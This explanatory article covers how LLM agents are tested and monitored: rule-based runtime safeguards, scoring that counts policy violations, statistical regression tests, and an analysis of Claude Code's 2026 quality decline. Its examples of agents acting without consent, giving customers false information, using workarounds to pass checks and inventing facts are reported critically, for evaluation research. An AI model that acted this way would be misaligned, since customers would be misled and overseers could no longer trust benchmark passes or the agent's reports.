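Soteria's advantage varied between tests. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and one of the rule-based monitors averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria. However, only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both succeeded and obeyed every rule. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as GPT-5.4-mini alone.

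### Contracts with probabilities

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a specification that allows for random variation in the agent's behaviour. A contract contains preconditions, invariants that should hold throughout a session, limits on things like spending, and recovery actions. The invariants and limits can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard one breaks the contract, while a violation of a soft one is acceptable if the agent recovers in time.

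A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives the full definition, which has three parameters, p, δ and k. The probability that a session contains no hard violation must be at least p. There must also be a probability of at least p that whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within k steps. If the lookup rule were a hard constraint and p were 0.95, the contract would allow violations in up to one session in twenty, whereas Soteria's monitor would block every violation.

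The framework also measures drift, a gradual departure from the intended behaviour:

D = 0.6 × (weighted shortfall in compliance) + 0.4 × (change in the mix of actions)

The second term compares the agent's recent actions with those in a reference session. Both terms run from 0 to 1, and users can change their weights. If an agent drifts at rate α and the contract's recovery actions correct it at a faster rate γ, Bhardwaj proves that average drift stays within α/γ. A recovery rate ten times the drift rate would keep average drift at or below 0.1.

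In 1,980 sessions, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Much of that difference is unsurprising, since an agent without a contract has no such constraints to check. Bhardwaj's framework was also tested as a rule-based monitor in the Soteria experiments. Agents using it broke at least one rule in 10% to 48% of airline tasks, depending on the model. He et al. set up that comparison themselves, so the framework might do better with a different configuration.

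The original method for combining several agents' contracts assumed that, after a correct handover, one agent's compliance does not depend on what happened inside the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in 18,000 two-agent missions. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If each agent fails 10% of the time, both would fail in 1% of missions if their failures were independent, but in about 9.5% with this much overlap. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor safeguard against the first copy's mistakes.

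### Contracts over time

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" (G), "until" (U) and "eventually" (F). Their rule that a refund must follow a policy check is:

(¬Refund U Check) ∨ G ¬Refund

The rule allows a refund only after a check has happened, and it is also satisfied if no refund ever happens. Unlike the lookup rule, it does not compare order numbers, so a check on one order would permit a refund on another unless the author added a condition to link them.

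Each contract separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its environment. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that the policy service supplies valid authorisations. If that assumption fails, the result does not count against the agent. Xiao and colleagues also prove that live and recorded checks agree for rules such as this one, where a violation is permanent. If the assumption holds, a recorded run fails exactly when the live check would have triggered a block at some point during it.

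Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. With blocking, the system stopped 98% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, and completed 90% of permitted ones, down from 91%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead stopped 94% of forbidden requests but cut completion of permitted ones to 64%. However, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover.

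| Framework | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | No tool call that would break a listed rule goes ahead | The formulas match the policy, and the tools behave as described |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | Hard limits hold, and soft ones recover in time, with at least a stated probability | The starting conditions hold, and the estimated probability applies to real use |
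| Temporal contracts | The monitor blocks permanent violations, and a recorded run gets the same verdict every time | The environment meets the stated assumptions, and the harness reports events faithfully |

### Should testers grade the path?

Anthropic advises grading the result in most cases, because it considers tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls too rigid.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) show what that approach can miss. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent in each run obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails any of these six checks.

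| Model | Shop, passed | Shop, passed without violations | Airline, passed | Airline, passed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. When a run also had to be free of violations to count as a success, pass^4 fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original shop score, but lower when violations were counted.

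In one airline run, the customer asked for a refund as a certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, so the agent used a gift card without asking. The agent had also told the customer that a flight leaving at 23:00 would leave at 5 p.m. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final reservation was correct.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model, so most of the problems the judge reported were real. But many of the violations had little to do with the order of actions. Depending on the model, 24% to 35% of the airline violations were actions that broke policy. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy or the data, which a rule about tool calls would not catch.

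The choice of rules can also largely determine the score. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never completed a task four times in a row without a violation. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a ban on sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its score rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. Breaking this ban would matter far less to a customer than a refund paid to the wrong card.

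Grading only the result can also be too rigid. In another run that Cao and colleagues examined, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking, which the policy allows, and the customer accepted. The run passed only because the customer ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking, which would have changed the database and made the run fail.

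The two positions are compatible if testers require or forbid only the steps that matter in themselves and leave the other steps to the agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts of this kind. They accept any of several valid outcomes, including a justified refusal or a transfer to a human, and state the limits on the agent's behaviour separately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar idea to live systems, where the agent may follow any strategy whose calls comply with the contract. Its proof of compliance assumes that the model of the system covers every state the run can reach, including states caused by outside events.

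A tester can decide whether a step belongs in the rules by asking whether the airline would object to its absence even if the result were correct. The airline would object to a missing identity check, but not to an extra flight search. The lookup rule is also reasonable, because an agent that cancels without a lookup is right only by luck. Soteria's flown-flight rule is harder to defend as written, because it accepts only one tool, and an agent that learned the same fact from the flight-status tool would break the rule.

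People sometimes disagree about what the policy forbids. In one Soteria example, an agent upgrades a ticket to business class so that it qualifies for cancellation, then cancels it. The Soteria paper calls this an unauthorised workaround, but none of its published airline formulas forbids it. The run passed the benchmark's database check, which suggests that the benchmark's annotators expected the upgrade.

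### Conditions that depend on language

None of Soteria's 98 formulas covers the airline's requirement of an explicit "yes" from the customer, because consent appears in the conversation and the formulas apply only to tool calls.

A tool call can also contain information from the conversation that nobody has verified. The airline's insurance covers cancellations only for health or weather reasons, yet Soteria's published formula accepts any insured ticket. The formula could check the "reason" argument of the cancellation call, but the agent fills in that argument from what the customer wrote, so the check would depend on the agent having understood the customer correctly.

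The temporal contracts can test whether a message matches a text pattern, but this is an unreliable way to tell what the message means. A search for the word "yes" would miss Mia Li's consent in "In that case just cancel it" and would count "Yes, I see, but don't cancel anything yet" as consent when it is a refusal.

A model judge could read the conversation and decide whether the customer agreed to this cancellation, and the formula could take that true-or-false answer as an input. The formula would apply the rule exactly, but its result could be wrong if the judge's answer was wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 134 (89%).

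The airline could avoid the problem by asking the customer to press a button that shows the reservation number and the terms. The harness would record the press as an event, and a rule like the lookup rule could require a matching press before each cancellation. This works only for decisions the airline foresaw when it designed the buttons, and customers who phone would still have to consent in words.

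## AgentAssay: telling a regression from chance

A rule about the trace can show that one run went wrong, but not that a new version of the agent is worse, because the old version also failed sometimes. Suppose an airline's agent succeeds in 80% of its runs. After a developer shortens its prompt, it succeeds in 77 of the next 100. An unchanged agent would succeed in 77 or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the shorter prompt made the agent worse.

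### How many runs a comparison takes

Before testing, the developer has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real fall of a given size, usually 80%. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, the number of independent runs of each version is about:

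n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%, n is about 2,940. With only 100 runs of each version, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a three-point fall. With 2,940 runs of each, the standard error is 1.1 points. The next section describes a real drop of 3% that tests missed before release.

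The fall is squared in the formula, so larger falls need far fewer runs:

| Fall in success rate | Runs of each version, separate tasks | Runs of each version, same tasks (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 1,470 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 550 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 150 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 40 |

Detecting the support agent's drop in accuracy from 93% to 71% after a silent update would take only about 44 runs of each version. The number of runs also depends on the starting success rate, because results vary less when nearly every run succeeds. Detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 420 runs of each version, a seventh of the number needed to detect a fall from 80% to 77%.

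The last column assumes that both versions attempt the same tasks and that the developer compares their results task by task. A hard task then lowers both versions' scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for this case, which subtracts 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) from the bracket above, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same task. At a correlation of 0.8, detecting the fall from 80% to 77% takes about 590 tasks. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of tasks required by a median factor of 2.15.

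Pairing helps only if some tasks are harder than others. If an agent has the same 80% chance on every task, two identical copies of it will fail on different tasks, the correlation will be zero, and pairing will save nothing.

### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

A team with 50 tasks could reach 2,900 runs by running each task 58 times, which would show very accurately how the agent does on those tasks. But if the shorter prompt has broken refunds to gift cards and none of the tasks involves a gift card, repeating the tasks won't reveal the failure.

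Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Let K be the number of runs of each task by each version. The variance of the measured difference is then:

(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / (number of tasks)

The σ² terms measure how much each version's results vary between runs of the same task, and repeats shrink them. The first term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task, and only adding tasks reduces its effect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6 points, while 1,980 different questions run once each would lower it to about 4.2.

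Treating repeated runs of one task as independent also makes the result look too certain. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for model evaluations, warns against this error.

However, repeats are more useful for regression tests than this example suggests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when similar models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually contributes more error than variation between questions. In one comparison of two training methods on 500 programming tasks, the difference rose from 1.7 standard errors with one result per task to 3.5 when Wang averaged results from five successive checkpoints of each model. Two versions of an agent that differ by one line of a prompt are probably at least as similar, so a few repeats of each task are worthwhile. After that, the money is better spent on new tasks.

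### A third verdict

AgentAssay, an open-source framework that Bhardwaj released in March 2026, builds these calculations into ordinary test software. Its tests can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

AgentAssay checks one version against a required success rate by computing a 95% confidence interval for the version's true rate. The test passes if the whole interval lies at or above the requirement, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the test is inconclusive, and it remains so after 100 runs. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85% and the test passes.

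A comparison of two versions fails only if the observed drop in performance is both statistically significant and at least δ, a minimum size the team chooses. It passes only if the drop is not significant and the test had enough statistical power to detect one. The power requirement prevents the common mistake of running an agent ten times, finding no significant difference and concluding that nothing has changed.

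The requirement about δ lowers the test's power in a way that Bhardwaj's proof does not account for. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, and the test cannot then return "fail". Its power is therefore about 50%, not the promised 80% or 90%, however many runs the team does. A team that wants to catch falls of ten points should set δ well below ten.

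The new version can go into use if it passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour. A failure blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged agent would have a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario, which again takes more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with an expensive model, and most of the framework is meant to reduce that cost.

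### Stopping early

A developer who checks the results after every run and stops at the first significant difference will raise too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to look significant. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the statistician Abraham Wald pioneered them for quality control.

AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose it has to decide whether an agent's success rate is 90% or 80%, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad one. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

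1. A success lowers the score by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
2. A failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1, so one failure cancels about six successes.
3. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Until then, testing continues.

Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average when the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The average rises to about 80 when the true rate is 85%, because the evidence then favours neither result.

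The tasks have to run in random order, or a batch of easy ones at the start could end the test before the hard ones come up. The model also must not change during the test. The sequential test compares the new version with a fixed number, not with the old version. If the team got its 90% from 50 runs of the old version, that figure is uncertain by about eight points in either direction, and the test does not account for this.

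AgentAssay can also start a new test from earlier results. The guarantee on error rates then holds only if the new version's success rate is within δ/2 of the old one's, but the team is running the test to find out whether the rate has changed by more than that.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A pass or fail result omits most of the information in a trace, so AgentAssay also reduces each trace to 14 numbers, which Bhardwaj calls a behavioural fingerprint. They describe how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. Hotelling's T², a statistical test, then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions, allowing for correlations among the numbers.

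Comparing fingerprints can reveal a change that doesn't affect the success rate, such as an agent that has begun to search five times before each booking. The fingerprint also changes when an agent improves, for example by no longer making unnecessary searches, so a difference is a reason to read some traces rather than to block a release. The fingerprint can also miss serious faults, because it counts tool calls without recording their arguments. An agent that refunds the wrong order may use the same tools, in the same number of steps, as one that refunds the right order.

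### Planting faults to test the tests

To find out whether a set of tests would notice a regression, a team can cause one. AgentAssay extends mutation testing from code to the other components of an agent system. It has twelve kinds of planted change:

| Component | Planted changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, delete an instruction |
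| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, make a description misleading |
| Model | Substitute a similar model, or an older or weaker one |
| Context | Cut it short, add irrelevant passages, reorder it |

The tests detect a change if the verdict differs, or if the success rate or the distribution of outputs or trace features shifts significantly. The distribution criterion is loose, because a synonym that makes the agent's replies slightly longer would count as a detected fault although nothing is wrong. Bhardwaj reports no mutation scores, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works.

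Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, did run such an experiment. They made 1,084 altered versions of ten multi-agent systems and ran the agents 29,601 times, repeating each test three times and taking the majority result. The baseline test suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, such as a ban on using a certain tool, and caught only 19% to 28% of these changes. A likely reason is that removing a ban has no visible effect until a task leads the agent to do what the ban prohibited, and few ordinary tasks do.

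### What old traces can reveal about a new version

AgentAssay's largest claimed saving comes from reusing recorded traces. A team can check stored runs against a new rule, or count which tools those runs used, without paying for more model calls. But these checks only describe the version that produced the traces, so they can't show how the agent would behave after a developer changes the prompt.

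Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires runs of the new version, and that stored traces can replace only the runs of the old one. Reusing stored runs halves the number of new runs, but they must come from the same tasks and conditions. If the provider has updated the model since the team recorded them, the comparison will attribute the effects of both changes to the new prompt.

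Old traces can test a new version directly when the change is confined to the harness. A developer who rewrites the code that reads tool requests can run it on thousands of recorded model outputs and check that it still extracts the same requests. This works only until the new code would send the model a different input, because the trace has no reply to that input. Huo and colleagues note that developers still lack practical tools for replaying failures reliably enough for regression testing.

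The old runs also help with planning because they show how much results vary between tasks and between repeats, both of which are inputs to Miller's formula.

### The claimed saving of 78% to 100%

Bhardwaj's experiments comprised 7,605 runs and cost $227. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The runs were very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model. The main comparison covered four of the models:

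| Method | Runs per check | Cost per check | Saving | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system with recorded traces | 0 | $0 | 100% | 94% |

The saving was 78% because every run in this comparison succeeded. A sequential test stops soonest when no run fails, and an unbroken series of successes always stops it at the same point, so the reported figure is 22 runs with no variation. The test would save less with an agent that sometimes fails. In the example above, it would save about half the runs for an agent with a true success rate of 90%.

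Bhardwaj planted no regression, so the detection rates don't measure how well each method finds one. The two methods that scored 0% were correct, because there was no fall in success to detect. The paper also doesn't describe any deliberate change that the fingerprints should have found, so their 86% detection rate may include many false alarms. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation.

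The 100% saving applies only to checks on existing traces. For detecting a regression, the two well-supported savings come from Wald's method, which saves roughly 50% when the agent is clearly good or clearly bad, and from reusing the old version's runs.

### Running fewer tasks

Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing them, including random choice. They used published results from ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each, and found that no method was best at both predicting an agent's overall success rate and exposing failures.

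Category Partition was the best method overall for predicting the success rate. It sorts tasks by features such as topic, length and whether they mention an error message, then takes one from each category in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, its error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random choice. For one agent, it cut the cost of a test from $225 to $47. But on a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice, and it also did worse than random choice on τ-bench's airline tasks.

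Running the tasks that a language model rated hardest exposed more failures than choosing tasks at random. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of this method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, while random choice found about 27. The success rate on the hardest tasks was about 26 points below the overall rate, so a team that compared it with an earlier score on the full benchmark would see a large drop even if the agent had not got worse.

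These results carry over only partly to regression testing, because Asgari and colleagues compared different agents, not successive versions of one. If both versions run the same subset, some of the selection error should cancel out, but the smaller sample still makes small regressions hard to detect. With 100 tasks run once by each version and a correlation of 0.5, a team can reliably detect a fall of about 12 points, but not a fall of 3 points.

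Hard tasks are also a poor choice for detecting a decline, since a new version cannot do worse on a task that the old version never solved. Tasks that the old version nearly always solved are more informative, but if the team selects them by their past results, some will have passed by luck, and even an unchanged agent will score lower on them the next time. The team can avoid this by running the old version again after choosing the tasks and using only the new results as its baseline.

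## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes behind one decline in quality

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were fairly sure it had got worse but didn't know what had changed. A developer running a regression test, by contrast, knows what changed and wants to find out whether performance fell. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Claude Code ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out the cause.

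On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the complaints to three separate changes to the harness or its settings, with the model itself unchanged.

### Three changes and their dates

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
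| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt instruction limiting the length of the model's text | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons in writing before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's quota. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

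The problems users noticed depended on how they worked. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and often resumed old sessions had one problem from 4 March and a second from 26 March. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the second problem remained, so this user might have concluded that effort was not a cause. Developers who called the model through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

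None of the three changes was active from 10 to 16 April, yet Fortune published an article about the backlash on 14 April and Axios published one on 16 April. Complaints take time to reach the news, so these dates are consistent with Anthropic's account, but they show that the date of a complaint is weak evidence of its cause.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A fault that affects only some sessions is hard to see in an average. Suppose a bug lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, but only in a tenth of sessions. The overall rate falls to 78%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that drop takes about 6,500 runs of each version. A tester who knew to look only at the affected sessions would need about 80.

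### What happened after an hour

Claude Code's requests to the model normally include the model's earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation. The server can reuse its saved computations, known as the cache, only up to the point where a new request first differs from an earlier one, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains.

The server deletes the cache after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break is expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and spends a significant part of their quota on one message. Anthropic's engineers wanted to make that message cheaper by leaving out old reasoning. The design had three steps:

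1. The user returns after more than an hour and sends a message.
2. The harness tells the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The cache is already gone, so changing the text costs nothing extra.
3. From the next request on, the harness sends the full reasoning history again.

Because of the bug, the harness never reached the third step and instead repeated the instruction from the second step with every request until the user closed the program. Whenever the model produced a new block of reasoning, the previous one disappeared. Ten requests after the break, the model's context still contained all its recent edits and tool calls, but only the latest reasoning behind them. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning from the current turn.

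The agent might work out, for example, that it must not rename a function because another program depends on it. A few requests later it would have lost that conclusion, so it might rename the function or reread the same files to work it out again. Users described the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

Deleting reasoning was meant to save tokens once, but the bug also made it waste tokens on every later turn. Each deletion changes the text, which makes the cache unusable from that point on, according to *Context editing*, Anthropic's documentation for this feature. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected, but it has published no measurement of the effect.

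### Why reviews and tests missed the bug

Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It arose from the combination of Claude Code's handling of history, the API and the model's reasoning, so tests of single parts were unlikely to find it. The API removed the reasoning as the harness instructed, and the model then worked from the history that remained.

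An end-to-end test would have caught it only if the session sat idle for an hour, or the tester moved the clock forward, and the conversation then continued for several turns. Even then, a grader that looked only at the finished code might have passed the run, because the agent can often work out its lost reasons again. A check on the requests themselves would be more dependable. In the format of the hotel example, it could look like this:

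```
Scenario: A user returns to an old session
  Given a session that has been idle for 61 minutes
  When the user sends three more messages
  Then the third request includes the reasoning
       that followed the first and second messages
```

Ordinary code can check the last line, provided that the trace records the input to each model call as well as the output.

Some people routinely work in sessions they have left idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test suite of short, uninterrupted tasks leaves out much of what such a user does.

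Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who tried the public version therefore often saw it work correctly. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

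### How Anthropic found each cause

Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, so nobody had to search for this cause. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company judged this acceptable. When users complained, Anthropic added notices reminding them that they could change the setting, but most kept the default, and after further complaints it restored high effort. The tests had measured the loss in quality correctly but could not measure whether users would accept it.

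Anthropic depended on users to find the idle-session bug. Some sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. After finding the cause, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for automated review. It concerns one bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts each model had or how many false alarms it raised. Opus 4.7 also came out only after the bug had been fixed. The more practical lesson is that a reviewer needs to see the repositories on both sides of the connection between harness and API, because it is unlikely to notice a mismatch from one side alone. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories.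 This access is important because Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code.

Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks and seen no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

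Ablation is a direct way to identify a cause because everything else stays the same. But removing one line at a time can mislead when lines interact. Suppose an agent scores 80 without either of two instructions and 77 with both:

- If each instruction does the full damage alone, removing one leaves the score at 77, and both look harmless.
- If the damage occurs only when both are present, removing either one restores the score to 80, and each looks fully responsible.

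Anthropic writes that the length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the second case may apply here. Testing every combination would separate the effects, but ten prompt lines have 1,024 combinations.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or runs, and reliably detecting so small a drop can take thousands of runs, or more when several lines and evaluations are compared. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared for both models, and removing a line is so easy that Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

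### One developer's logs

VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD filed a complaint on GitHub on 2 April, based on 6,852 recorded sessions and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ calls the complaint an independent audit and says the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes.

The dates do not support that reading. The full analysis, published by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 30 January to 1 April. It therefore ends two weeks before the length limit and includes only one week of the idle-session bug. Its most useful measure is how many files the agent read for each edit it made:

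| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

About two-thirds of the fall came before March, when none of Anthropic's three changes was in effect, so the changes can explain at most the rest.

The analysis attributes the decline to reduced reasoning, noting that quality fell as Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. Stored logs no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude, which wrote the analysis, may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That objection does not affect the count of files read. Cherny attributed the February decline to Claude Code's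 switch to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. The switch came with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February.

Cherny later found more direct evidence that adaptive thinking could cause errors. He read five transcripts from another user and reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort had not caused the errors. The agent had not reasoned on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user reported similarly poor results afterwards. Anthropic's report of 23 April does not mention adaptive thinking, which remains a plausible fourth cause that nobody has publicly confirmed or ruled out.

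The logs can't show whether the agent caused the whole decline, because the developer's work changed too. In February the developer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March the developer was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the worst one. Different projects need different amounts of reading, so the change in work may explain some of the fall in reading.

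The analysis also reports that a script that stopped the agent from giving up early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is even weaker evidence, because the developer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. A better test would be to run some tasks from early February several times each with the old and new versions of Claude Code, with adaptive thinking on and off.

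### Similar complaints from a different component

Users had also complained of an inconsistent decline in August and September 2025, when the causes lay in the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of them. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.
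- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a bug in the compiler for the same chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration, depending on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were running.

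In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem, which also hid the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to failed conversations that users had not reported.

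A user can't tell these two episodes apart from poor answers alone, but can by comparing answers from the same model accessed in different ways. In spring 2026, the same task sent through the API with a different harness would have shown none of the three problems. In 2025 the API was affected too, so the useful comparison was between hosting companies. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

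After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. The live tests are well suited to finding a faulty server, but they would miss the idle-session bug if each one began with a fresh session.

### What a company's own report can establish

Only Anthropic has the full history of changes to its system and the results of its internal tests, so its report is the best evidence for what changed and when. The explanation of the idle-session bug is especially credible because it accounts for both the forgetfulness and the quota complaints and includes the version that fixed the bug. Outsiders can also check parts of the explanation, since Claude Code runs on users' computers and they can record what it sends.

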